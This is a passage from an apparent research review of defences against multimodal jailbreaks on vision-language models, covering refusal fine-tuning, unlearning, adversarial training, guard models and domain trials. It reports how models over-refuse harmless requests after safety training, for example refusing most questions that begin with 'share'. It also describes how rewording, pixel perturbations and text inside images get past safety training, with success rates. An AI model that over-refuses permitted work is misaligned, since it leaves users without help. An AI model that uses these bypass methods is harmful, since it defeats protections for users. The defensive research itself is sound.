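The jump from 0.23% to 54.98% for the mixed version reflects both rewording and extra tries. Rewording alone, with one try, raised attack success to 24.66%. If three tries were independent and each had that chance, at least one would succeed 57% of the time, so the extra tries can account for the rest of the increase. The 29% given earlier for one try is probably the share of replies that weren't refusals, because 24.66% of replies were successful attacks and another 5.20% were irrelevant to the question, for a total of nearly 30%.

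Some of the rewordings were easier to answer. With one try, they raised attack success by 10 points even on the model without safety training, mostly because it gave fewer irrelevant replies. Its refusals fell only from 5.66% to 3.62%, while the mixed version's fell from 99.77% to 70.14%. Easier questions can't explain a drop that large, so the shortcut is real. But attacks still succeeded much less often on the mixed version than on the model without safety training (24.66% against 74.43% with one try, and 54.98% against 90.27% with three), so "mirage" is a little too strong a word for what refusal training achieved.

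The scoring leaves some doubt about how harmful the successful replies were. The judging model is instructed to check whether a reply is detailed and relevant to the question, not whether it would help someone do harm. So a careful answer that corrected a hateful caption without refusing would count as a success for the attacker.

The test on harmless questions gives the clearest result. When Chen and colleagues reworded each question to begin with "share", the mixed version's refusal rate rose from 4.48% to 91.76%. They reworded each question only once, so extra tries don't explain the rise. The untrained model refused 0.36% both before and after, so the new wording didn't make the questions seem dangerous to every model. The mixed version might refuse a radiologist who typed "Share the main finding in this film" but answer one who asked what the main finding was.

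Larger models and other tests gave similar results. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA with mixed training, three rewordings raised attack success from 0.45% to 57.01%. On FigStep, where the harmful request is in the image, rewording the typed question raised attack success from zero to 20% for the smaller model. An optimised string of extra text raised attack success on VLGuard to only 5.54%. However, Chen and colleagues optimised that string on the undefended model, whereas they chose the opening word by studying the defended model's training data, so only the opening-word attack was adaptive.

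The problem can also appear without any rewording, when the model is tested on a new dataset. The mixed version refused 68.68% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, compared with 14.72% for the untrained model, and still complied with 14.34% of the harmful ones. On VLGuard's test set, both rates were below 5%.

SPA-VL has a similar weakness, but with different words. Chen and colleagues took a model trained with PPO on 30,000 items and reworded harmful questions to begin with a word that is rare in that dataset. Attack success rose from about 12% to nearly 30% with one try and passed 60% with more. Starting harmless questions with "what", which makes refusal less likely with VLGuard, raised refusals from 39% to 79%. Their explanation is less convincing here, since a rare word has no strong link to either refusing or answering. The model may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar phrasing.

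The 39% is also surprising because Zhang and colleagues had reported that helpfulness rose as they added training data. But their scores, which came from GPT-4, reflected safety as well as helpfulness. A polite refusal could score well, so this measure can miss over-refusal.

### Unlearning instead of refusing

Machine unlearning changes a model so that it loses particular knowledge or behaviour. Chen and colleagues used it to replace the part of the training objective that teaches refusals and kept a second part that preserves normal answers. With negative preference optimisation (NPO), the new loss for an unsafe example x is

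$$\ell_u = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

This is close to DPO with only a rejected example. Training lowers the probability of x compared with the original model, and the pressure to lower it weakens as it falls. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.6, which reduces the pressure to about 12% of its initial strength when the probability reaches a hundredth of its starting value. They used the unsafe questions themselves as the rejected examples.

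Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal features:

$$\ell_u = \|M_\theta(x) - c\,v\|_2^2$$

$M_\theta(x)$ stands for the features that three early layers of the language model compute from an unsafe question and a harmful reply. The vector v is random, and c sets its length. Training moves the features of harmful material towards this meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little useful information. Another term keeps the features of harmless material close to their original values.

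NPO and RMU both performed much better than mixed fine-tuning when questions were reworded. With three tries, attack success was 12.92% for NPO and 10.18% for RMU, compared with 54.98% for mixed fine-tuning. When harmless questions began with "share", the refusal rate was 11.69% for NPO and 7.56% for RMU, compared with 91.76% for mixed fine-tuning. Ordinary ability fell only slightly, with RMU lowering accuracy on a standard set of questions about photographs from 78.5% to 77.0%.

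RMU makes the model safe mainly by making its replies irrelevant. On the original unsafe questions, 93.96% of the RMU model's replies were irrelevant and only 4.75% were refusals. NPO's replies were more evenly split, with 46.42% irrelevant and 51.09% refusals. A patient who asked a hospital's RMU-trained assistant how to misuse a medicine would usually get an irrelevant reply, with neither harmful advice nor a warning. Staff who checked the logs for refusals would miss nearly all of these requests.

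Irrelevant replies also make the over-refusal figures harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal by counting rejections of harmless questions. If "share" made the RMU model give a meaningless answer, that answer would not count as a rejection, so the 7.56% figure may understate the damage. The accuracy tests provide some evidence that the model can still answer ordinary questions, but those questions were not reworded to start with "share".

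Chen and colleagues describe unlearning as label-free because it has no target refusals, but someone still has to separate unsafe questions from harmless ones, and the opening words predict that separation just as well. A model could in principle learn to scramble its features whenever a question contains "share". The low attack success after rewording suggests that this happened much less than with refusals, though the experiments don't show why. A developer could also rewrite the training questions so that harmful and harmless ones begin in the same ways. This would take little work for a dataset of 3,000 pairs, but Chen and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

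Unlearning also worked with a random tenth of the safety data. The attack success rate with RMU was 7.51% on the original questions and 22.12% after three rewordings. With NPO, the rates were 5.17% and 18.77%. Both rates after rewording were less than half the 54.98% for mixed fine-tuning on the full set. The smaller sample also lowered RMU's refusal rate on harmless questions beginning with "share" to 1.97%.

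### Whether text alone can protect against images

Typed harmful requests are easier to collect than ones that come with images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, therefore asked whether unlearning on text alone would protect a model against image attacks. The language model processes both kinds of input, so a change there could affect both. Their objective has three parts:

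$$\min_\theta \; -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term makes harmful replies less probable, the second makes a refusal more probable, and the third keeps the model's answers to normal questions close to the original. Unlike NPO, the first term doesn't weaken as harmful replies become less probable, so the other two have to keep the model usable. Chakraborty and colleagues trained only the language model, with LoRA.

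The next table shows attack success on LLaVA-1.5, measured with Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. Jailbreak in Pieces splits a harmful request between image and text. miniJailBreakV is a mixed collection of attacks.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | — |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
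| Unlearning on FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusals on FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 hours |
| Refusals on JailBreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

The training text contained no image attacks, so the second row is a test on a held-out attack family, and the result is impressive. It does not show that text is better training material than images, because the text dataset covered many kinds of harm, while FigStep has 500 questions on ten topics. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained refusals on JailBreakV, a more varied image dataset, the result on split requests was almost as good as with text unlearning. They acknowledge that coverage matters more than whether the examples include images. They did not try unlearning on JailBreakV, which would have been the fairest comparison.

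Zong and colleagues' text-only refusal training had nearly the opposite result. It stopped plain typed requests but barely affected FigStep. Even typed harmful instructions still succeeded 85.1% of the time when they came with a harmless picture, down from 87.5%. The model had apparently learned to refuse in conversations without pictures.

The two experiments used different text datasets, training methods and tests, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Chakraborty and colleagues did not train on text-only refusals, and Zong and colleagues did not try unlearning. Unlearning may transfer better because it makes harmful replies less probable whatever the input, while refusal training mainly teaches a response to certain kinds of question, but the breadth of the text dataset is an equally plausible explanation. A hospital could try text-only training first because it is cheap, then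 test the model with harmful requests attached to ordinary X-rays.

It would also need to check whether the model refuses harmless requests. Chakraborty and colleagues mainly tested usefulness by measuring accuracy on questions about photographs and the quality and variety of typed answers. Accuracy on the photograph questions hardly changed, but such accuracy can stay level while over-refusal rises, as happened when Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA on VLGuard alone.

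### Results on newer models

Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, in two sizes. Researchers still use VLGuard on newer models. *DailySafe* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the full VLGuard training set to compare with other defences.

Better models still over-refuse after safety fine-tuning. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites results from Rong and colleagues for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before it answers. Fine-tuning on VLGuard raised its refusal rate for harmless requests on the MOSSBench benchmark from 21.0% to 95.0%. Fine-tuning on Think-in-Safety, a dataset that includes written reasoning about safety, raised it to 64.0%.

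These figures fit the idea that VLGuard teaches a crude rule for refusing, but they don't show that opening words are the cause. A shortage of ordinary examples in the training mixture could have a similar effect, as it did in LLaVA. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* also reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on a different mixture made the model safer with only a modest rise in over-refusal.

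## Experiments that generate attacks for training and test on families left out

In 2025 three groups combined refusal training, which relies on requests that somebody has written down, with a search for altered pixels, which requires no collected attacks but doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse. Each group described its method as the first of its kind. Their training programs search for an input that pushes the model towards complying with a harmful request, then train the model to refuse anyway. A developer supplies a list of harmful requests, perhaps only 100, and the program generates new attacks during training. A hospital with few examples would want to know whether the model also resists attack families that the search never used.

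### SafeMLLM: attacks made of vectors

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeMLLM, which alternates between an attack step and a training step. The attack step uses no picture. Pictures reach LLaVA's language model as vectors, so SafeMLLM puts eight adjustable vectors before the typed request, where the image would go, and eight more after it, where an attacker might add text.

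Suppose the request is for help with a false insurance claim. GPT-4-turbo has written two openings for the reply, one that agrees and one that refuses, and the model gives them probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$. With the model's weights fixed, the program adjusts the vectors for 40 rounds to reduce

$$-\log p_{\text{yes}} \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

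The first term makes agreement more probable, and the second makes it more probable relative to refusal. An attack could make the agreeing opening a thousand times more probable and still fail if the refusal remained more probable. Yin and colleagues set λ to 0.1. When they removed the second term from both steps, attack success on three 13-billion-parameter models rose from zero to an average of 13.7%.

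The training step keeps the vectors fixed and swaps $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ in the formula, which makes the refusal more probable. It updates the projector and the language model through LoRA and leaves the image encoder frozen. The update also includes a loss on ordinary questions about pictures, which preserves the model's usefulness. Each of the 250 training rounds uses four of the 100 harmful requests, so each request comes up about ten times, with a new attack each time. Training takes about four hours on one GPU.

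Including ordinary questions in the training data matters a lot for some models. When InstructBLIP was trained without them, GPT-4-turbo rated its answers to harmless questions 2.0 out of 10 instead of 7.3. One model trained this way refused, on safety grounds, to count the sinks in a bathroom. LLaVA's rating hardly changed.

Replacing pictures with eight vectors seems to weaken protection only slightly. When Yin and colleagues optimised a real image instead, attacks on the smaller LLaVA succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 6% when they used the vectors, but each training round took four times as long.

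The table gives attack success averaged over two sizes each of LLaVA, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. VLGuard's figures cover only the two LLaVA models.

| Test attack | What the attacker changes | No defence | VLGuard | SafeMLLM | Left out of SafeMLLM's training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Pixels | 64.0% | 62.0% | 1.5% | No, the search is similar |
| VAA | Pixels | 35.8% | 8.8% | 0.4% | No, the search is similar |
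| GCG | A string after the request | 59.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | No, the search is similar |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text around the request | 81.2% | 71.0% | 0.2% | Only the method is new |
| FigStep | The request appears as text in an image | 35.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | Yes |
| MM-SafetyBench | Key words appear under a generated picture | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | Yes |

SafeMLLM did far better than VLGuard in the first four rows. The attacks in those rows resemble SafeMLLM's training, even though the program never altered a pixel. The front vectors occupy the image's place in the input, and ImgJP, like the program, searches for an input that makes the model start by agreeing.

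FigStep and MM-SafetyBench test attack families left out of training, and SafeMLLM passed both. But VLGuard did about as well on LLaVA without searching for attacks, so these tests can't show that the generated attacks were responsible. R2D2 and CAT, which train only the language model against text attacks, make a better comparison. R2D2 searches for strings of text and reduced FigStep's average success from 35.0% to 26.0%, while CAT perturbs word vectors and reduced it to 18.7%. Training against text attacks can therefore help against requests inside images, but not reliably. SafeMLLM may have done better because it trained with the projector attached, though the methods differ in other ways too.

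The FigStep test had only 50 questions, so when no attack on a model succeeded, the 95% upper bound on that model's attack success rate is 5.8%, assuming the questions are independent. Yin and colleagues ran ImgJP for only 100 rounds, far fewer than Schlarmann and colleagues' attack on LLaVA needed, so a longer search might break SafeMLLM more often.

With SafeMLLM, the average score on MM-Vet, a general ability test of 217 questions about pictures, rose from 28.1 to 29.3. However, the smaller InstructBLIP's score for reading text in pictures fell from 22.6 to 13.5. A model that reads badly could resist FigStep just because it can't read the instructions in the picture, but FigStep also failed on LLaVA, whose reading scores didn't fall. MM-Vet doesn't include the harmless but alarming-sounding questions that VLGuard-tuned models refused, so SafeMLLM could cause more over-refusal than these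 scores suggest.

### E²AT: altered pictures and text together

E²AT, first called ProEAT, trains on attacks that alter real pictures and real text. In *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) paired 520 harmful questions with ImageNet photographs. The program first alters a photograph, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, to make a harmful reply more probable. It then searches over 20 rounds for text that has the same effect when added to the question. Finally, it updates the projector and the language model to refuse the altered combination while still answering ordinary questions correctly.

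The program also gives more weight to whichever goal has the higher loss. It keeps running averages of the loss on attacks and the loss on ordinary questions, and weights each loss in proportion to its average. If the averages are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A further term compares both losses with those of a reference model, to keep the new model's behaviour from drifting.

The projector has its own loss, which trains it to produce similar outputs for an altered picture and the clean one. FARE trains the encoder in a similar way, but compares its output with that of a frozen copy. A projector that produced the same output for every picture would minimize the loss as Lu and colleagues write it. The ordinary questions presumably prevent this, but the loss could still lead the projector to pass on less detail.

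The table gives attack success before and after training, followed by accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of ordinary questions about pictures.

| Test | LLaVA | Bunny | mPLUG-Owl2 | Left out of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, "logic" | 64% to 0% | 23% to 0% | 59% to 1% | Only the method is new |
| Typed, "persuade" | 25% to 1% | 7% to 0% | 26% to 2% | Only the method is new |
| Typed, "template" | 69% to 8% | 46% to 1% | 69% to 14% | Only the method is new |
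| FigStep | 36% to 18% | 42% to 0% | 32% to 14% | Yes |
| Pictures related to the request | 32% to 0% | 15% to 0% | 31% to 3% | Yes |
| Average attack success | 45.2% to 5.4% | 26.6% to 0.2% | 43.4% to 6.8% | |
| Ordinary accuracy | 54.5% to 57.7% | 55.4% to 54.7% | 65.0% to 61.5% | |

Protection carried over to both image tests on Bunny. On LLaVA, FigStep still succeeded half as often as before, while VLGuard reduced its success rate to zero. VLGuard did worse on "template" requests, which succeeded 50% of the time and were the main reason its average was 11.2%.

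The LLaVA figures aren't consistent, though. The paper reports three different results for versions that all have 57.7% accuracy and seem to share their main settings. In the main comparison, FigStep succeeds 18% of the time and the related pictures never do. In a comparison of training attacks, the rates are 7% and 27%, and in a comparison of perturbation budgets, they are 4% and 16%. Averaged over all five tests, the first two sets of results are close, at 5.4% and 7.2%, but FigStep succeeds more often in the first and the related pictures in the second. Relying on any of these figures for a single family would be unwise until another group repeats the experiment.

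FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' method of hardening only the encoder, had mixed results against text in images. FigStep's success rate fell only from 36% to 34% on LLaVA and from 42% to 38% on Bunny, which fits the earlier argument that FARE preserves whatever information about printed words the original encoder passed on. But on mPLUG-Owl2 the rate fell from 32% to 4%, so that argument doesn't hold for every model.

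Lu and colleagues also trained Bunny with one type of attack left out at a time. Training on text strings alone left average attack success at 27%, about the same as with no training, and raised the success rate of "logic" requests from 23% to 40%. Training on altered pictures alone reduced the average to 7% and stopped every "logic" request. Oddly, pictures gave more protection than text against typed attacks. Perhaps ten rounds of string search produced attacks too weak to teach the model much. Each result seems to come from one short training run, so it may not replicate.

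The wording of the refusals involved another trade-off. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA to give one fixed apology, FigStep's success rate fell to zero, but the model's accuracy was 50.5% instead of 57.7% because it had started to apologise in response to legitimate questions. Training on varied refusals written by GPT-4 avoided much of this loss.

Lu and colleagues also ran three attacks that they call adaptive, and their success rates fell from 68% to 2%, from 98% to 8% and from 100% to 8%. They assume that the attacker knows the defence but don't explain how they adjusted the attacks to it. One of the three, GCG, also generated the training strings. These results show resistance to known attacks aimed at the trained model. Testing an attack designed around E²AT's own losses would give stronger evidence.

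### Adversary-aware DPO: preference pairs under attack

Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, applied the same idea to DPO, with its chosen and rejected replies and its frozen reference model. Weng and colleagues first train the reference model to give safe replies under attack, and preserve its ordinary ability with 500 examples from LLaVA's training data. They then train the final model with

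$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the image and request, δ is a change to the image that makes the rejected, harmful reply $y_r$ as probable as possible, and $\pi_{\text{AT}}$ is the hardened reference model, which gets the clean image. Suppose the two models are still identical and β is 1. Without an attack, the loss is 0.69. If altering the X-ray halves the probability of the refusal and makes the harmful reply four times as probable, the loss rises to 2.2, so training has more to correct. A second version perturbs the model's joint internal features for the image and text instead of the pixels.

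The 200 harmful training examples already cover most of the channels in the tests, so the tests say little about new families.

| Test | Closest training material | Left out? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixels (two methods) | Images or features altered by a similar search | No |
| Jailbreak prompts drawn in an image | Requests drawn as text | No |
| FigStep and MM-SafetyBench examples | Requests drawn as text, and generated pictures | No |
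| Typed jailbreak prompts with a related picture | Typed requests with a blank picture | Only the method is new |

Weng and colleagues report that their method lowers attack success more than existing safety fine-tuning on almost all of these attacks and preserves ordinary ability on four benchmarks. They describe this as broad protection, but much of the range of attacks they tested was also in the training set. This doesn't count against the method as a practical defence, since a developer who has 80 examples of text in images should use them. But a hospital that has none can't tell from these tests how well the method would protect it.

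### Learning from one observed attack

All three methods start from harmful requests and use a program to find the attack. A hospital might instead have, for example, one successful attack in its logs. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this case for text in *Rapid Response*. They used six strategies for jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to do what it should refuse, and trained defences on one or a few successful examples of each strategy.

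Peng and colleagues first used a language model to summarise the strategy behind an observed attack and write new attacks in the same style with other harmful aims, for a total of 1,000 attempts per strategy. In the most successful defence, they left the main model unchanged and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a separate model that checks requests before the main model receives them, on the observed attacks, the generated ones and harmless questions from real users. They set its threshold so that it blocked harmless questions about as often as before.

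With one example per strategy, this guard reduced attack success by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of them. These are relative reductions, so altered attacks that had succeeded 50% of the time would succeed 3.2% of the time. Peng and colleagues averaged the results over GPT-4o and two smaller models. A defence that matched fixed text patterns also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions.

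The number of generated attacks mattered a lot, while using a more capable model to write them helped the defences less consistently. This is encouraging for a small field, since generating text takes few resources. But training on generated attacks may also teach the guard to recognise patterns specific to the generating model. PHANTOM has a similar weakness, because many of its samples share a template.

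The altered versions are also less new than they sound. In one strategy, for example, the altered version misspells sensitive words, translates some and inserts random characters. Another strategy's original version, which the guard had presumably learned from, does the same things. Because the guard saw at least one example of every strategy, the benchmark does not test it on a strategy absent from training. The 93.6% therefore measures transfer to a new method within a known strategy, not to a new attack family.

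Peng and colleagues tested only text attacks. A hospital could fairly easily adapt the approach to requests drawn inside images, since a program can render any sentence a language model writes. For pixel perturbations, the hospital would need to use a search instead of the language model, and someone would still have to stage each new attack that uses a physical sticker. The approach also requires the hospital to notice the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can identify a harmful reply after the model has sent it, which is harder when the harm is a plausible but wrong reading of an X-ray.

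### Detectors that need no examples of the attack

Some detectors try to get around the shortage of examples by looking for signs that any attack might leave. JailGuard changes an input in several ways and checks whether the results differ in meaning, on the theory that attacks are more fragile than harmless questions. CIDER measures how the similarity between image and text shifts. Other defences use a model to judge content. QGuard and Llama Guard 4 check the request, while MLLM-Protector checks the reply and rewrites it if it is harmful. AdaShield adds a defensive instruction to the prompt.

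Jia and colleagues ran these defences on GPT-4o against the same four attacks. CS-DJ, FigStep and MML put text inside an image, and HIMRD splits a harmful request between image and text. The table gives attack success for some of their 13 external defences, with a simple average added.

| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 25.5% |
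| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| CIDER | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% | 19.5% |
| AdaShield | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% | 22.0% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.9% |

JailGuard and CIDER, two detectors that need no attack examples, stopped most CS-DJ attacks but almost no MML attacks, even though both methods belong to the same family. A new method can therefore be as hard for a defence as a new family, and a single test on text inside images would have given the wrong impression of both detectors.

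QGuard has nearly the opposite pattern. If a developer blocked any request that either QGuard or CIDER flagged, an attack would have to pass both, so success on each test should be no higher than the lower of their two rates, which is 3.2% on CS-DJ and less on the rest. But the pair would also block every harmless request that either flagged, and these results don't measure over-refusal. QGuard's 0.1% on MML is much less impressive if it blocks anything in MML's unusual format than if it recognised the hidden request.

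Jia and colleagues also tested two defences on LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate from 15.5% to zero and HIMRD's from 20.2% to 1.2%. VLGuard was not built from either attack, so the HIMRD result is some evidence that refusal training carries over to split requests. CoCa requires no training. It compares the model's word probabilities with and without a written safety instruction and exaggerates the difference, which reduced HIMRD's success rate to 0.3%.

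MML's success rate rose slightly with VLGuard, from 0.67% to 1.13%, and Jia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have created a new weakness. Judging by the rounding of their percentages, each test probably had about 1,500 attempts. The rise would then be from 10 successes to 17, which chance could easily explain.

MML succeeded 0.67% of the time on LLaVA but 56.6% of the time on GPT-4o, which has far more safety training. LLaVA probably resists MML because it can't work out the disguised text. A defence tested only on LLaVA can therefore seem to stop attacks that would work on a more capable model, and most of the experiments with generated attacks used LLaVA or models of similar age.

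Results from different papers are hard to compare even for one attack on one undefended model. Jia and colleagues measured a 15.5% success rate for FigStep on LLaVA, Lu and colleagues 36%, Yin and colleagues 40% on the smaller model, and Zong and colleagues 90.4%. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, since Jia and colleagues used a much stricter rule for success than Zong and colleagues did. A developer choosing between defences should compare them within a single study.

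### How an average can hide the family left out

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a model on three attack families, leaving out visual prompt injection, and then tests it on 1,000 attacks.

| Family | In training? | Attacks tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations | Yes | 300 | 60% | 2% |
| Request inside an image | Yes | 300 | 60% | 3% |
| Request split between image and text | Yes | 300 | 60% | 3% |
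| Visual prompt injection | No | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| All attacks | | 1,000 | 60% | 8.4% |

The training did nothing against injection, yet the hospital could truthfully report that attack success fell from 60% to 8.4%, a reduction of 86%. An attacker who tries each family will soon find that injection works and will go on succeeding 60% of the time. The average also depends on how many attacks of each kind the tester happened to have. With equal numbers, it would have been 17%. Families with few examples for training usually have few for testing as well, so the average gives the least weight to the family where the defense is most likely to fail.

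One held-out family could be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to train four models, each without a different family, and report each model's result on the family left out of its training. A fifth model, trained on all four families with the same total number of examples, is needed for comparison. If that model also failed on 55% of injection attacks, the problem would be the training method, and collecting more examples might not help. If it failed on only 3%, the other 57 points would be due to having no injection examples in training. PHANTOM contains no visual prompt injection, so the hospital would need another source for those attacks.

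Deleting a family's samples from the training data is also not enough to leave it out. Yin and colleagues' training program never altered a pixel, yet its vectors prepared the model for pixel attacks, so a tester has to consider how an attack works as well as what it is called. Test results can also affect the choice of training settings. Lu and colleagues recommended a budget of 8/255 after comparing three budgets on FigStep and related pictures. Neither attack appeared in the training data, but the budget was chosen using results on both, so the final scores on them are probably a little too good. The hospital should choose its settings using only the families it trains on and run the held-out test once.

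An experiment that holds out an attack family should also test harmless inputs that use the same channel as that family. A model that refuses every image containing text would score perfectly on FigStep but would also refuse an X-ray with the patient's name printed in the corner.

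## Trials in medicine, driving and robotics

Most experiments so far used general-purpose models and everyday photographs, but researchers have also tried to protect models that read scans, drive cars and control robot arms. Many of these trials do not use adversarial fine-tuning, partly because attack examples are scarce. The medical trial puts a few examples in the prompt, and the driving trials filter the camera image or train on unaltered road data. Only the robotics trials rely mainly on fine-tuning with attacks or other disturbances.

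### Medicine: examples in the prompt

To make medical models refuse requests for help with fraud and similar harms, Xue and colleagues put a few question-and-answer pairs in the prompt before the user's question. Language models wrote these examples instead of specialists, and the medical model tends to imitate them. This is in-context learning rather than fine-tuning, so no weights change and the effect disappears once the examples are removed.

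Each refusal example pairs a harmful question about a type of scan with a refusal, and each ordinary example pairs a harmless clinical question with a direct answer. Safety fine-tuning needs the same two kinds of data, so a hospital could also train on these pairs. Xue and colleagues report results only for the prompt version, which leaves open whether training would work better.

They tested two versions of LLaVA-Med on the O2M images. The table gives attack success for plain harmful questions and over-refusal for harmless ones, averaged over 11 types of scan and organ.

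| Examples in the prompt | v1, attack success | v1, over-refusal | v1.5, attack success | v1.5, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.58% | 2.12% | 61.52% | 3.03% |
| 2 refusals | 17.88% | 30.56% | 44.75% | 4.44% |
| 4 refusals | 13.43% | 22.78% | 42.61% | 4.60% |
| 8 refusals | 21.31% | 12.78% | 45.10% | 4.70% |
| 16 refusals | 32.63% | 6.31% | 47.32% | 4.70% |
| 16 ordinary answers | 60.76% | 1.67% | 56.92% | 2.83% |

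Two refusal examples had a large effect on v1, but four did better on both attack success and over-refusal. Xue and colleagues present adding more examples as a way to ease over-refusal. Going from four to 16 did reduce v1's over-refusal to 6.31%, but it also more than doubled attack success.

The tradeoff between stopping harmful questions and blocking harmless ones depends on how many questions are harmful. Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 1,000 questions, ten of them harmful. Compared with no refusal examples, two would stop five or six more harmful questions but block about 280 more harmless ones. Sixteen would stop four more harmful questions than no examples would, and block about 40 more harmless ones. Most hospitals would probably prefer 16, although two give a lower attack success rate.

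The examples do more than make the model refuse at random. A filter that refused random questions until it reached 30.56% over-refusal would still leave attack success at about 51%, far above the 17.88% for v1 with two examples.

LLaVA-Med v1.5 changed much less on both measures. It uses Mistral-7B instead of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B may follow examples in the prompt less closely. A hospital that upgraded its model would therefore have to choose the number of examples again.

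To limit over-refusal with only a few examples, Xue and colleagues mixed refusals with ordinary answers, testing several proportions with four examples in total. The order of the examples mattered a lot. When the refusals came last, attack success was lowest and over-refusal highest. When the ordinary answers came last, attack success stayed close to its level with no examples. The examples closest to the question seem to influence the model most. Random order gave results in between, and Xue and colleagues chose it as their default.

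The scoring makes all of these figures less certain. A program identified refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" or "illegal". The refusal examples contain such words, so the model may learn to use them even when it goes on to give harmful advice, and the program would still count the answer as a refusal. The program also didn't check whether answers to harmless questions were correct. It would count a confident misreading of a scan as a good answer, so the trial doesn't show whether the examples affect diagnosis.

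The synthetic questions were also fairly mild. GPT-4o rated the refusal examples at about 3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means moderately harmful. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their test questions were short and clear, and that real ones may be more ambiguous.

They also tested pixel perturbations at budgets of 8/255 and 64/255, optimised text strings and two fixed prompt templates. These attacks succeeded more often than plain harmful questions, but mixed examples still reduced their success. The refusal examples also made the pixel search harder, keeping its loss higher at every step. However, each search ran for at most 20 rounds, while Schlarmann and colleagues needed thousands for their strongest attack on LLaVA, so a longer search might succeed more often.

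An attacker could alter a patient's scan to cause a wrong diagnosis. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) found that image changes computed on general CLIP models can also mislead medical models that the attacker has never had access to.

### Driving: filtering the camera image

Robust accuracy is the natural measure for a driving model, because the model has to read signs and detect pedestrians correctly despite an attack. It can't protect passengers by refusing to answer.

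*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the driving model's weights unchanged and puts a detector in front of the model. The detector tries to reconstruct each camera frame block by block and measures the errors. Large errors concentrated in one area suggest a patch, such as a sticker on a sign, and large errors spread across the frame suggest a pixel perturbation. NutVLM covers a suspected patch with grey.

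When NutVLM detects a possible pixel perturbation, it changes the prompt instead. It uses CLIP to compare the frame with the user's instruction. If their similarity is below 0.2, it takes three optimisation steps to find a text vector that matches the frame better, then converts this vector into words and adds them to the end of the instruction. In the published example, these words are mostly fragments, so a reader couldn't tell from them what the correction does.

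The team ran its main tests on Dolphins, a driving model, using CADA, an attack that comes in four strengths and is designed for driving systems. The team scored the answers out of 100. For perturbed frames, the score combines accuracy, similarity to reference answers and a language model's rating over six tasks. For patched signs, the score is only the language model's rating.

| Test | No attack, undefended | No attack, NutVLM | Strongest attack, undefended | Strongest attack, NutVLM |
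|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed frames | 45.03 | 46.83 | 40.86 | 41.74 |
| Patched signs | 55.57 | 56.07 | 50.86 | 53.64 |

The grey masking seems to work. Over the four attack strengths, it raised the average score by 4.7 points on patched signs but by only 0.5 points on clean signs. The evidence for the prompt correction is weaker. On perturbed frames, NutVLM gained 1.8 points without an attack but only 0.9 points under the strongest one, so its score fell further under attack than the undefended model's did. Any gain on clean frames is odd, because the defence should leave those frames unchanged. Some of the gain may come from false alarms that happened to help, or from variation between runs.

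The *NutVLM* abstract reports an improvement of 4.89%. This appears to be the sum of the average gains in the two tests, 1.06 and 3.83 points, although the tests use different tasks and scores.

An average over six tasks can also obscure a drop in an important one. Under the strongest attack, NutVLM raised the score for recognising the weather from 35.4 to 38.5 but lowered the score for traffic lights, the task that matters most to a driver, from 59.0 to 54.8.

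The detector's accuracy on the driving frames was 72%. The team attributes many of the errors to the weakest attack, whose frames the detector could hardly distinguish from clean ones. They designed the detector's decision rule after examining how CADA changed the reconstruction errors, so CADA was not entirely new to the detector.

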